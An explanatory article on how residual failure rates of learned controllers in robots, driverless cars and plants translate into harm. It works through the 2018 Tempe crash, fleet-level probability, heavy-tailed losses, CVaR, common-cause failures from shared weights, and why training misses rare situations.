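# Residual failure rates and tail risk in learned controllers of physical machinery

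## What is a learned controller, and what does its residual failure rate measure?

A learned controller is a trained model whose outputs command a machine, such as a driverless car, a robot arm or a chemical plant. The controller's behaviour comes from data or trial and error instead of rules that an engineer wrote. Learned controllers already run humanoid robots on factory lines and driverless taxis in cities. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the company's total at more than 200 million miles with no human driver.

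The residual failure rate is how often a controller still fails, per hour, mile or task, after its developers have finished building and testing it. A good controller's rate is small but not zero, so failures add up over many machines and hours. Because the machines have mass and speed, some of these failures injure or kill people.

### The control loop

Any controller, learned or not, works in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for finding hazards in complex systems, describes a controller as sending control actions to a process and receiving feedback from it. The controller contains a control algorithm, which picks the actions, and a process model, which represents what the controller currently believes about the process. Many problems start with errors in the process model. If it shows a car in Park when the car is in Reverse, even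 a sensible control algorithm will choose a dangerous action.

In a driverless car, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sense the road. The model turns their signals into a planned path, and the steering, brakes and motor move the car along it. Other drivers react to the car's movement, which changes what the sensors measure next.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. Suppose the gripper closes and misses the cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for that cup, the hand may have been late, or the reaching arm may have blocked the camera's view. The robot needs new evidence to tell these causes apart, and without it may go on to the washing step with an empty hand.

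A process plant runs the same loop with different parts. Sensors measure temperature, pressure and flow, and the controller sets valves, pumps and heaters. With a learned controller, a trained policy would set the valves. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists chemical-plant and refinery control among the systems whose malfunction can cause serious harm.

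### What training changes

Early factory robots followed if-then rules. Gaba, Rana and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence*, describe assembly-line machines that welded along fixed paths and could not cope with a shifted part, a worn tool or an unexpected obstacle. But an engineer could read the rules and compare them with a written specification.

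A learned controller chooses actions using a policy, a rule that maps what the machine senses to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network to reduce a "loss", a score of how wrong its outputs are on the training data. The National Academies point out that the specification of such a component is its set of training examples. The network contains no written rule such as "brake for a person outside a crosswalk", so whether the car brakes depends on what the examples contained and on how the network extends them to new scenes. At present, no one can find the gaps in what the network has learned by inspecting its insides.

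Real machines combine trained parts with rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driver models that learn to generate sequences of actions, and a separate onboard layer that verifies each trajectory before the car follows it. A dangerous action can therefore come from the trained part, the rules around it, or the way the two interact.

### From failure to harm

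A failure here is any time the controller gives the wrong command for the situation, or gives none when it should have acted. This can happen without any part breaking. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose leg sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. The software responded to them by shutting down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

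A hazard is a condition of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), written for the writers of safety standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Whether a hazard leads to harm often depends on luck. If a plant releases toxic gas and the wind carries it away from the town, there was a hazard even though nobody was harmed. Leveson and Thomas keep the terms separate because engineers can act on the release but can't control the wind.

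Severity is how bad the harm is when a failure causes harm. Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could hurt someone, counted in hours, miles, tasks or machines. ISO/IEC defines risk as a combination of the severity and probability of harm, where the probability depends on exposure, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Operating conditions are the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which the machine is approved.

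A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved all of these. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash using data from an Uber test car that was driving itself at night. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car at 44 mph, and the software classed her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label switched between unknown object and vehicle, then changed to bicycle. Each change discarded the record of where she had been, so the software predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane like ordinary traffic, never that she would walk across. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it identified a bicycle in the car's path. By then a stop needed harder braking than the design allowed, and a programmed one-second delay began. Uber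 had added the delay so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car struck her at 39 mph and she died at the scene.

The car had reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, and it was within its operating conditions. Uber allowed tests at up to 45 mph on city and rural roads, in any level of darkness, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The failure was that the controller misread an object and made a wrong prediction. The hazard was a car traveling at more than 40 mph toward a person without adequate braking under way. The car also had a human check, a person who could notice a wrong action and stop it before it did harm, but she was looking down until about one second before impact.

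Machine learning was only part of the cause. Engineers wrote the one-second delay and the rule that discarded the tracking history. The unsteady classification led to a death because of how the surrounding design handled it. Uber later changed the software to keep the history when a label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

### Units, and how to convert them

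Developers quote failure rates per task, per hour, per mile or per demand. Robot makers favour rates per task because their machines do countable jobs. Rates per hour suit anything that runs continuously, such as an industrial plant, and rates per mile suit vehicles. Rates per demand suit equipment that matters only when it is needed. For an emergency shutdown valve, the rate is the fraction of times it failed to close when the plant needed it to.

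Converting between tasks and hours takes one extra number, the pace of work:

failures per hour = failures per task × tasks attempted per hour

*Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, reports both a success rate and the average time between human interventions, so the two can be checked against each other. Its robot policy completed 124 tasks in an hour of logistics work, and a person had to step in every 137.4 seconds on average, or about 26 times. If each intervention ended a failed attempt, the robot made roughly 150 attempts and failed 17.3% of them. This matches the measured success rate of 82.7%, though "83% success" and "a person steps in every two and a quarter minutes" give rather different impressions of the same hour.

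Converting a vehicle's crash rate from miles to hours requires its average speed. At an average of 25 mph, one crash per million miles is one per 40,000 hours of driving. A change of unit can also greatly change how large a risk seems. The National Academies convert the 2022 fatality risk of jet airliners, 0.11 per million flights, into one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

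Rates per demand are harder to convert because the conversion also requires knowing how often the demand arises, which depends on the surroundings rather than the controller. One such demand is yielding to a pedestrian who steps out. After the Tempe crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on that stretch of about 500 feet, which carried some 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. A concert nearby probably inflated the pedestrian count. On a busy shopping street, the same car would have to yield far more often per mile, so its failure rate per mile would rise even if its failure rate per demand stayed the same. A rate per mile measured in one city therefore depends partly on conditions in that city.

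Some published comparisons don't convert error rates to the same unit. The National Academies compared the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common requirement of one error in a billion. The accuracy is measured per picture, while the requirement, in aviation at least, is usually per hour of flight. The gap is certainly very large, but it can't be read directly from the two figures, because a car's cameras take many pictures a second and one misread frame often does no damage.

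### Why "99.9% success" means little by itself

In June 2026, AGIBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, streamed six days of work from a tablet factory and reported 64,828 tasks in a little over 64 hours, with a 99.99% success rate (AGIBOT, 2026). That is about six failures, or one per ten hours of operation. Rounding alone means the count could be between three and ten, and the failure rate per robot-hour was lower because several robots shared the work. At the same pace, a 99.9% success rate would have meant about one failure an hour. A household robot doing ten tasks a day at 99.9% would fail about once every hundred days.

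AGIBOT had earlier claimed "over 99%" for a line producing up to 310 units an hour. Christa reports in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that Xiaomi's humanoid had a success rate of 90.2% in a three-hour run in March, at 76 seconds a cycle, and later reached 98%.

| Run | Success per task | Attempts per hour | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Habilis-β*, logistics | 82.7% | about 150 | about 26 |
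| Xiaomi in March, from Christa | 90.2% | about 47 | about 4.6 |
| AGIBOT, earlier line | over 99% | up to 310 | at most about 3 |
| AGIBOT, June livestream | 99.99% | about 1,000 | about 0.1 |

The denominator is also questionable. Yicai Global's *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* gives the same 99.99% alongside a count of about 17,000 tablets. If the rate is per tablet, that would be about two misses rather than six. Averages can also hide differences between tasks. The Robot Report covered GEN-1, a manipulation model from the company Generalist, which averages 99% over six tasks and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. If every attempt had an independent 99% chance of success, a run that long would occur about once in 70 million tries. Block packing must therefore be far more reliable than the average, and some of the other tasks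 may well be less reliable.

The failure rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed. In *LEAF* (2026), a test of whether robots notice and fix their own failures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra acted as the policy and succeeded in 50.0% of cases on the first attempt and 86.7% within three. The three-attempt figure may be the useful one for a robot sorting tablets, but only the first attempt counts for a car approaching a pedestrian.

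None of these percentages measures how serious a failure is. On the factory line, a failure might mean that someone has to pick up a tablet. But if cars yielded 99.9% of the time, and each of the 66 pedestrians on that 500-foot stretch in Tempe needed one car to yield each day, a car would fail to yield there about once every fifteen days.

### Why a residual remains

Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and according to the National Academies, even zero loss on the training data would guarantee nothing about new inputs. Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. Developers find failures through testing and fix them. The remaining failures come from situations that the tests did not include, or included too rarely for anyone to notice the problem.

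Conditions in use can also differ from those in training or testing. This difference is called distribution shift, and it can arise even in routine work. *Habilis-β* reports that policies with high success on single, carefully prepared trials got worse quickly when the robot repeated the job, probably because each cycle left things slightly out of place and the training data included few such starting points.

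A quoted rate is an estimate for one controller under one set of conditions, and it can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The case involved no learned component, and the makers had decades of experience with aircraft parts.

### Physical action compared with text

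A chatbot's wrong answer usually has no effect until somebody acts on it, and that person may spot the mistake. This protection is weaker when software runs the output directly. A wrong steering command takes effect immediately. In the Tempe crash, the system recognized an emergency about a second before impact, and the operator moved the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

Robots often cannot undo their failures. Gao and colleagues note that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its plan cannot continue. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calls failures in deployment costly, hard to diagnose and often irreversible. A developer who cannot work out why a policy failed has trouble showing that the fix worked.

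Physical failures can also harm people who had no part in the decision to run the machine, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice has at least chosen to use it. In Tempe, the car hit a woman who was crossing the road, while the operator, who had taken the job and wore a seat belt, was unhurt.

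## How does a small failure probability add up to serious harm?

A failure probability that looks tiny for one movement can still injure people regularly once a fleet makes millions of movements.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots makes 80 million movements a year that could hurt someone if they went wrong. That is 80,000 per robot, or one every six or seven minutes around the clock. The controller gets one in a million of these movements wrong. In 5% of these failures the robot touches a person, and 10% of those contacts cause a serious injury such as a broken bone.

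### The chance of at least one failure

Call the chance that a single movement fails p. The movement then goes right with probability 1 − p. If the movements are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, n movements all go right with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one fails:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For one robot over a year, p is 0.000001 and n is 80,000, so the chance of at least one failure is 7.7%. The whole fleet makes 80,000 movements in under nine hours, so it faces the same risk in that time. Over a year, the fleet averages 80 failures, and a year with none is practically impossible. By the same formula, a one-in-a-million failure has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million attempts.

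For machines that run continuously, engineers use a rate λ (failures per hour, say) and a running time T. Cut T into n short slices, each with a failure chance of λT/n. As the slices get shorter, the chance that nothing fails, (1 − λT/n)^n, approaches e^(−λT), so:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − e^(−λT)

Here λT is the expected number of failures in time T. The number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k failures is e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!. This model assumes a constant failure rate as well as independent failures. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls it the most popular model for planning reliability tests.

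Failures may not be independent. A robot with a smeared lens, for example, may fail ten times in one shift. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for such links between successive runs and includes driverless cars among its cases. If the warehouse failures always came in bursts of ten, a single robot would still average 0.08 failures a year, but its chance of having any would drop from 7.7% to 0.8%. Averages add up whether or not failures are independent, but the chance of at least one failure and the number of failures in a bad year both depend on how the failures are linked.

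### From failures to expected harm

Most failures hurt nobody. To get from failures to harm, multiply by the chance that a failure reaches a person and by how bad the result is:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × chance that a failure reaches a person × severity

Severity here is the 10% chance that a contact seriously injures someone. The warehouse fleet averages 0.000001 × 80,000,000 = 80 failures a year, which lead to 80 × 0.05 = 4 contacts and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 serious injuries. Over five years the average is 2 serious injuries, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%.

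A single robot has a thousandth of that rate, or an average of one serious injury every 2,500 years. Someone who worked beside it for 40 years would have a 98% chance of never seeing it seriously injure anyone. That experience would be consistent with the company's accident record, which covers a thousand robots running the same controller.

Other fields multiply almost the same quantities. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share lost in a default and the amount lent. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to software agents, using the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius". *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) multiplies probability by severity to select dangerous driving scenarios for testing.

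The multiplication is easy to get wrong because the factors are often correlated. An engineer might estimate the share of failures that touch someone, 5%, from how often a person stands within the robot's reach. But people block cameras and move unpredictably, so the robot may fail more often when someone is there. If it fails three times as often as when nobody is there, and every failure with a person in reach touches them, then about 14% of failures touch someone. The fleet then causes 1.1 serious injuries a year instead of 0.4, even though the overall failure rate is still one in a million. Nagaraj and Lee call this "wrong-way risk", a term from finance. It is safer to measure the share from actual failures, though with 80 a year across a thousand robots, collecting enough data takes time.

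Severity also needs a unit. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* grades robot contacts on a scale that starts at 1 for startling the operator, gives 4 to cuts and bruises that need treatment, and puts fractures higher still. It notes that severe finger injuries, including amputations, are common in US incidents with stationary robots. A scale like this ranks injuries, but its scores can't go directly into the formula because they don't measure how much worse one injury is than another. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, start by expressing every cost in money. Nagaraj and Lee keep a separate total for each kind of harm rather than trade them against each other at a fixed rate. Counting only serious injuries, as in the warehouse, avoids the problem but leaves out all other harm.

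### Why a small pilot sees nothing

Before buying 1,000 robots, the company would probably try a few. Ten robots working for six months would make 400,000 risky movements. The expected number of failures is 0.4, so there is a 67% chance of seeing none during the trial. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.002.

A clean pilot is therefore nearly certain, and it would be nearly certain with a much worse robot too:

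| True injury rate | Chance that the pilot sees no serious injury | Serious injuries a year in the full fleet |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 99.8% | 0.4 |
| 10 times higher | 98% | 4 |
| 100 times higher | 82% | 40 |

The company could easily go from a trial with no injuries to 40 serious injuries a year without any change to the robot. The more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failure data needed to prove it, which NIST calls the paradox of reliability analysis. A clean record puts an upper limit on the injury rate, but the limit from ten robots over six months is very loose.

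Pilots are still useful for finding common faults. Staff would notice a controller that failed once in 10,000 movements, because it would fail about 40 times in this pilot.

### When a few accidents do most of the damage

So far every serious injury has counted as one. Real accidents vary in size, and in some industries a handful of events account for most of the total loss. Losses have a heavy tail when very large ones stay fairly common, in the sense that their frequency falls only slowly as their size grows. The usual model is a power law:

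chance that a loss is at least S = C / S^μ

C sets the overall frequency, and the exponent μ sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With μ = 2, losses at least ten times as large are 100 times rarer. With μ = 0.7, they are only about five times rarer, so accidents in each tenfold band of sizes do roughly twice as much total damage as those in the band below. When μ is 1 or less, the model's average loss is infinite. Real losses have an upper limit, but the average then depends mostly on that limit, which few people know.

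Nuclear power is one of the better-studied cases. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, examined 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009, each of which killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. They found a tail exponent of about 0.7. The predictions they compared it with, which date from the 1950s to the 1970s, had a much thinner tail and understated the frequency of billion-dollar events by a factor of about 100. Sornette and colleagues note that specialists already suspected these predictions of missing extreme events.

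One explanation is that accidents cascade: an accident starts small, and at each stage it either stops or breaks through another barrier and grows. In a warehouse, for example, a robot might drop a battery pack, the pack might catch fire, and the fire might reach the shelving. Suppose an accident has an even chance of continuing at each stage, and the damage triples whenever it does. About one accident in a thousand will go through ten stages, and by then the damage is about 59,000 times the starting amount. Each further stage adds 1.5 times as much to the average damage as the stage before, because the damage triples while the probability only halves.

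After Chernobyl in 1986, the rate of nuclear events fell by roughly 70%, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the balance between large and small ones. Safety work had prevented accidents from starting but had done little to stop them from growing. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which uses a more complete dataset, partly disagrees, finding that the tail became heavier around 1980 and has been stable since, with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.6. In both analyses, the worst events did not become a smaller share of the total as events became less frequent.

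Not every machine has a tail like this. *Heavy-tailed distributions in fatal traffic accidents* (2009) found heavy tails in some measures of car and plane accidents, and tails that shrink quickly in others. *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) reports that a power law fits accident rates by severity in every category of labour it examined, mostly with an exponent near 1. Its evidence is that the data fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, which is a weak test because several other distributions also look nearly straight over a limited range. Physical limits also restrict how much harm some machines can do. One robot arm can only hit the people within its reach, whereas a chemical plant can release gas over a town.

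Heavy tails make past averages unreliable. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) notes that in some power laws with the "80/20" pattern, where a fifth of the cases make up four fifths of the total, 92% of observations fall below the true average. A company with a few years of accident costs has probably not yet had the accident that dominates its long-run average, so its records understate what the machines cost.

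One response is to count accidents and ignore their severity. *Statistical Assessment of Safety Levels of Railway Operators* (2020) recommends this for comparing railways, because deaths fluctuate far more than accidents do. In European years with exactly three severe level-crossing accidents, deaths ranged from 3 to 33. But counts can also rank risks wrongly. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) compared sensor readings from one driver on a motorway. A normal trip produced 41 readings beyond the warning threshold and a drowsy trip produced 31, so the normal trip looked riskier by count, even though the drowsy trip had more of the most extreme readings.

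### Measuring the tail

Majumdar and Pavone want a measure of risk that falls between the average outcome and the worst case. They ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a driverless car does not crash on average. Planning for the worst case is too restrictive, because a car built never to crash would, as they put it, never leave the garage.

One candidate is conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known in finance as expected shortfall, which is the mean loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. For the warehouse fleet, the 1% figure is the average number of serious injuries in the ten worst of 1,000 possible years. If the robots fail independently, those ten years have two, three or occasionally four injuries each, and the average is 2.9.

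CVaR builds on a simpler measure, value at risk, which is the loss that no more than a chosen share of outcomes exceed. For a loss Z and a share α:

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z > z) ≤ α

CVaR_α(Z) = the average of VaR_u(Z) over all u from 0 to α

Value at risk marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond that point are. If the worst outcomes became ten times worse, value at risk would stay the same but conditional value at risk (CVaR) would rise, which is why Majumdar and Pavone describe CVaR as measuring "how bad is bad".

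The average loss is a good enough measure of risk when losses are small, numerous and independent, and when someone can absorb a bad year. A large insurer covering minor robot damage in thousands of warehouses needs little else. The average misleads when rare outcomes account for most of it, because the typical year is then better than the average and the terrible year is much worse. It also misleads anyone who might not survive a terrible year, such as a small company that could go bankrupt or a person near the machine who could be killed.

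Some controllers use CVaR to choose actions. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trains a driving policy on CVaR because a policy trained for the best average reward can still have a real chance of unsafe outcomes. In *RiSE-Drive* (2026), a planner scores each possible path under many predicted futures and penalizes any path whose worst scores fall far below its mean. The choice of measure affects what the car does. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranked a few paths past a pedestrian by expected value, worst case, value at risk and CVaR, and found that no path ranked best under all four.

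These planners can only guard against futures they predict. In the Tempe crash, the software never predicted that the pedestrian would cross the road, so the worst future it predicted would probably have looked as harmless as the average one. The tail they consider is also much larger than one movement in a million. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives 0.1 as a typical setting, which means the worst tenth of outcomes.

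### One set of weights, a thousand robots

The warehouse calculation assumed that the robots fail independently. In practice they would probably all run the same network, with the same weights (the numbers set during training). They could therefore have a common-cause failure, in which one defect makes many machines, or several safeguards, fail together.

Suppose a second fleet also averages 0.4 serious injuries a year, but almost every year passes without any. Instead, each year there is a 0.4% chance that a hidden defect seriously injures 100 people. If 10% of contacts cause a serious injury, that takes 1,000 contacts, or one for each robot. An overnight software update that made every robot strike one person the next morning would cause that many contacts.

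| | Robots fail independently | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average serious injuries a year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a year with none | 67% | 99.6% |
| Chance of at least one in five years | 86% | 2% |
| 99th percentile year | 2 | 0 |
| 99.9th percentile year | 3 | 100 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of years (CVaR) | 2.9 | 40 |

The fleet with the shared defect would look safer for years. Even its 99th percentile year has no accidents, so a company that checked only value at risk at that level would see no danger. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) includes the disaster because it averages the worst 1% of years.

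Independent failures become more predictable as a fleet grows. With 100,000 robots at the same rate, the first fleet would average 40 serious injuries a year, and the mean of its worst 1% of years would be less than 1.5 times that average, down from about seven times at 1,000 robots. But if the number of people injured by a shared defect grows with the fleet, the mean of the worst 1% of years stays at 100 times the yearly average at any fleet size. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general result for agents that share a model: individual failures average out as the fleet grows, but the shared shock leaves a tail loss per agent that further growth does not remove. They study financial software and use illustrative numbers, but their proof assumes only a shock that hits every agent at once.

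Robots with the same weights can still fail at different times. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a study of control software in nuclear plants, explains that a software failure needs both a hidden defect and a trigger, an operating condition that activates the defect. Every copy of a network has the same defect, so the timing of the failures depends on the trigger. If the trigger is an odd-shaped box that turns up in one aisle a month, the failures will scatter across the fleet and look independent. If all the staff start wearing a new safety vest on Monday and the vest is the trigger, the failures will cluster, and the number of people hurt will depend on how quickly someone works out what is happening and stops the robots. Driverless-car companies have already had to recall whole fleets over one software defect.

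Shared defects also undermine backups. The beta-factor model, one of the oldest in the field, splits a component's failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a part βQ in which every component of the group fails together. For two components:

chance that both fail = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

Suppose a robot has two detectors for people, and each misses a person once in 1,000 times. If the misses were independent (β = 0), both would miss once in a million times. If 10% of each detector's misses are shared (β = 0.1), both miss about once in 10,000 times. Shorthill and colleagues expect shared failures to outnumber independent ones when the components run identical software. They let β go as high as 0.999, where the second detector adds almost no protection, compared with 0.3 in the hardware version of their method. Records of software failing this way are scarce, so they estimate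 β by scoring a design's defences, and the exact values are mostly expert judgement.

Using different designs helps to the extent that they fail in different situations. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) treats the correlation between failures as the deciding factor, and cites the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. The warehouse company could split its fleet into ten groups running ten different networks. If each network had an independent 0.4% yearly chance of a defect that injured 10 people, the average would still be 0.4 injuries a year, but the 99.9th percentile year would fall from 100 injuries to 10. The split would help much less if the networks failed in the same situations, as they may well do if they are trained on the same data.

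Shared weights do have two advantages. A correction reaches every robot at once, and all 80 million movements a year are evidence about the same network.

### Rates that change

All these figures assume that the failure rate stays at one in a million. When the rate varies over time, the formula needs the total accumulated over the period in place of λT. Writing λ(t) for the rate at time t:

chance of at least one failure by time T = 1 − e^(−H(T)), where H(T) = ∫ λ(t) dt from 0 to T

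According to NIST, failure rates in many kinds of equipment follow a "bathtub curve". The rate is high at first as faulty units break, levels off for most of the product's life, then climbs as parts wear out. The constant-rate formula fits only the flat middle period. Scratched cameras and loosened joints gradually cause distribution shift, even though a network's weights do not wear out.

Software updates change the failure rate suddenly. Suppose the warehouse company updates its controller every month, and one update makes failures ten times as frequent until the next one replaces it. That month raises the expected number of serious injuries for the year from 0.4 to 0.7. Most updates presumably improve the controller, but after each one, part of the accident record comes from a version that is no longer in use.

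Moving robots to new sites can increase harm even if they fail no more often. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 robots go to hospitals, where corridors are crowded and 25% of failures touch a person. The failure rate is still one in a million, but the hospital robots alone now cause 0.4 serious injuries a year, raising the fleet's total to 0.72. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines residual risk as an average over scenarios, and how often each scenario occurs depends on both the machine and its surroundings.

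Raw accident counts are a poor guide to changes in risk. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates how accident risk shifts when driverless cars enter a new city. It reports that the number of different driverless platforms in California grew sixfold in four years while reported accidents grew twelvefold. Without the miles driven, nobody can tell from these figures whether the cars became more or less dangerous.

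People also change how they behave around a machine. He et al. separate conditions that don't depend on the machine, such as weather, from those that respond to it, such as the behaviour of people who work with it. After a long run without accidents, in which a robot has stopped for them a hundred times, warehouse staff may start to walk closer to it. If that raises the share of failures that affect someone from 5% to 10%, serious injuries double.

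The company can test whether its rate is constant by counting failures. Serious injuries are too rare for this, because at 0.4 a year a doubling could go unnoticed for years. The fleet should average between six and seven failures a month. A month with 15 or more would occur by chance only about once in 22 years, so it would be good reason to suspect a change. This works only if the robots also record the failures in which they touch nobody, which make up 95% of the total. Failure counts would not reveal the effect of the move to hospitals or of staff walking closer, because neither changes the number of failures. To detect those effects, the company also has to count contacts, but there are only four a year, so a trend would take a long time to appear.

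## Why do learned controllers still fail in rare situations?

The failures that remain after testing tend to come from unusual situations. Further training reduces these failures less than one might expect, partly because the data contain few dangerous events and partly because of how controllers learn.

### The curse of rarity

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights. At each step, the training software calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss on each example in a batch, then averages the results to get the gradient, which determines how the weights change. In driving data, most examples show an open lane or a slow queue and carry almost no information about avoiding a crash. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the scarcity of informative examples is the root cause of the difficulty in making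 driverless cars safe.

They divide the examples into ordinary and critical ones. As far as safety is concerned, ordinary examples push the weights in directions that cancel out on average, so only the critical examples give a consistent push. But every ordinary example still adds noise. If ρ is the share of examples that are critical, then:

variance of the gradient from all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance from the critical examples alone

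If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, assuming that ordinary examples change the network's weights about as much as critical ones do. Liu and Feng think this assumption is plausible early in training, when the weights are still close to random. The factor is probably smaller later, once the network handles ordinary driving well.

Suppose one example in a million is critical, every push has a size of about 1, and the critical ones all point the right way. In a batch of 10,000 examples, the useful part of the gradient averages 0.000001, while the noise is about 0.01. About 99% of such batches contain no critical example at all. The batch would need a trillion examples, a million of them critical, to reduce the noise to the size of the useful part. A single critical example would give an equally clear signal if someone had picked out the critical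 ones beforehand.

A self-driving car, for example, has to predict what other road users will do. Liu and Feng put the chance of a dangerous move by another driver at around one in a million. A model that always predicts normal driving is therefore almost never wrong, but it misses the moves that cause crashes. A model that overestimates the chance of such moves makes the car too cautious to be useful. Research on recognizing rare objects in images usually deals with a much easier problem, in which the rare classes are about a hundred times rarer than the common ones.

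Training only on critical events is an obvious remedy, but someone has to identify those events first. The network needs near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. Much of a crash recording is also uneventful until another road user does something unexpected.

Rare failures are easier to handle in simple systems. In an example from He and colleagues, engineers can calculate the chance of a rare failure on an offshore platform because they can analyse the whole system mathematically. Nobody can do this for a city street, which has too many possible scenes.

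### Small errors that build up

Many robots learn by imitation. A person demonstrates the task, and the network learns to copy the person's action in each situation. The demonstrations mostly show situations that a competent person gets into. If a car trained this way drifts half a metre toward the kerb, it has few examples to copy from that position, so its next steering command is more likely to be wrong and it may drift further.

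Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the network chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator would reach. Then:

expected cost of the network ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

The square comes from mistakes that the network never recovers from. The chance that it makes its first mistake at any given step is at most ε. In the worst case, that step and all later ones each add 1 to the total loss. Summing over the possible times of the first mistake gives ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is about half of T²ε.

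With an error chance of one in 10,000, this worst-case sum is about 0.5 for a task of 100 steps and about 50 for a task of 1,000 steps, so making the task ten times longer makes the sum a hundred times larger. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the total would be only Tε, or 0.01 and 0.1 respectively. Real tasks usually fall between these figures, because a robot can often return to a familiar position.

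DAgger, a method from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), uses corrective data to reduce the extra cost. The network controls the machine while an expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Developers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. The data then includes the network's own mistakes and how to recover from them. The extra cost falls to roughly uTε, where ε is now the chance of error in situations that the network itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

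If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with the task length, T. But if one wrong action can send a car off a bridge, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. Corrective data therefore helps most with mistakes that leave time to recover.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested expert corrections in a kart-racing video game. A network that learned only from an expert's laps kept falling off the track, and extra laps did not help because they were too similar. After 15 rounds of corrections, the kart stopped falling off. Each round requires letting a flawed controller make mistakes, which would be dangerous with a real truck. The corrections also cover only the mistakes that the network makes while the expert is recording, so they will rarely include a one-in-a-million mistake.

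Robots that perform long chains of tasks have a similar problem. The failures that accumulate over long jobs include drift during execution and errors passed from one subtask to the next (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*).

### Confident and wrong

Distribution shift can cause a controller to misread its surroundings while the software keeps running and reports no error. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) calls it a silent failure when a machine acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world.

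A network's confidence is an unreliable warning of failure. A typical classifier divides its confidence among the labels it knows, so an unfamiliar object still receives one of those labels, sometimes with a high score. A policy likewise outputs an action for any input. In the Tempe crash, the label kept changing, which the software could have used as a sign of trouble, but a network can also fail without any such sign.

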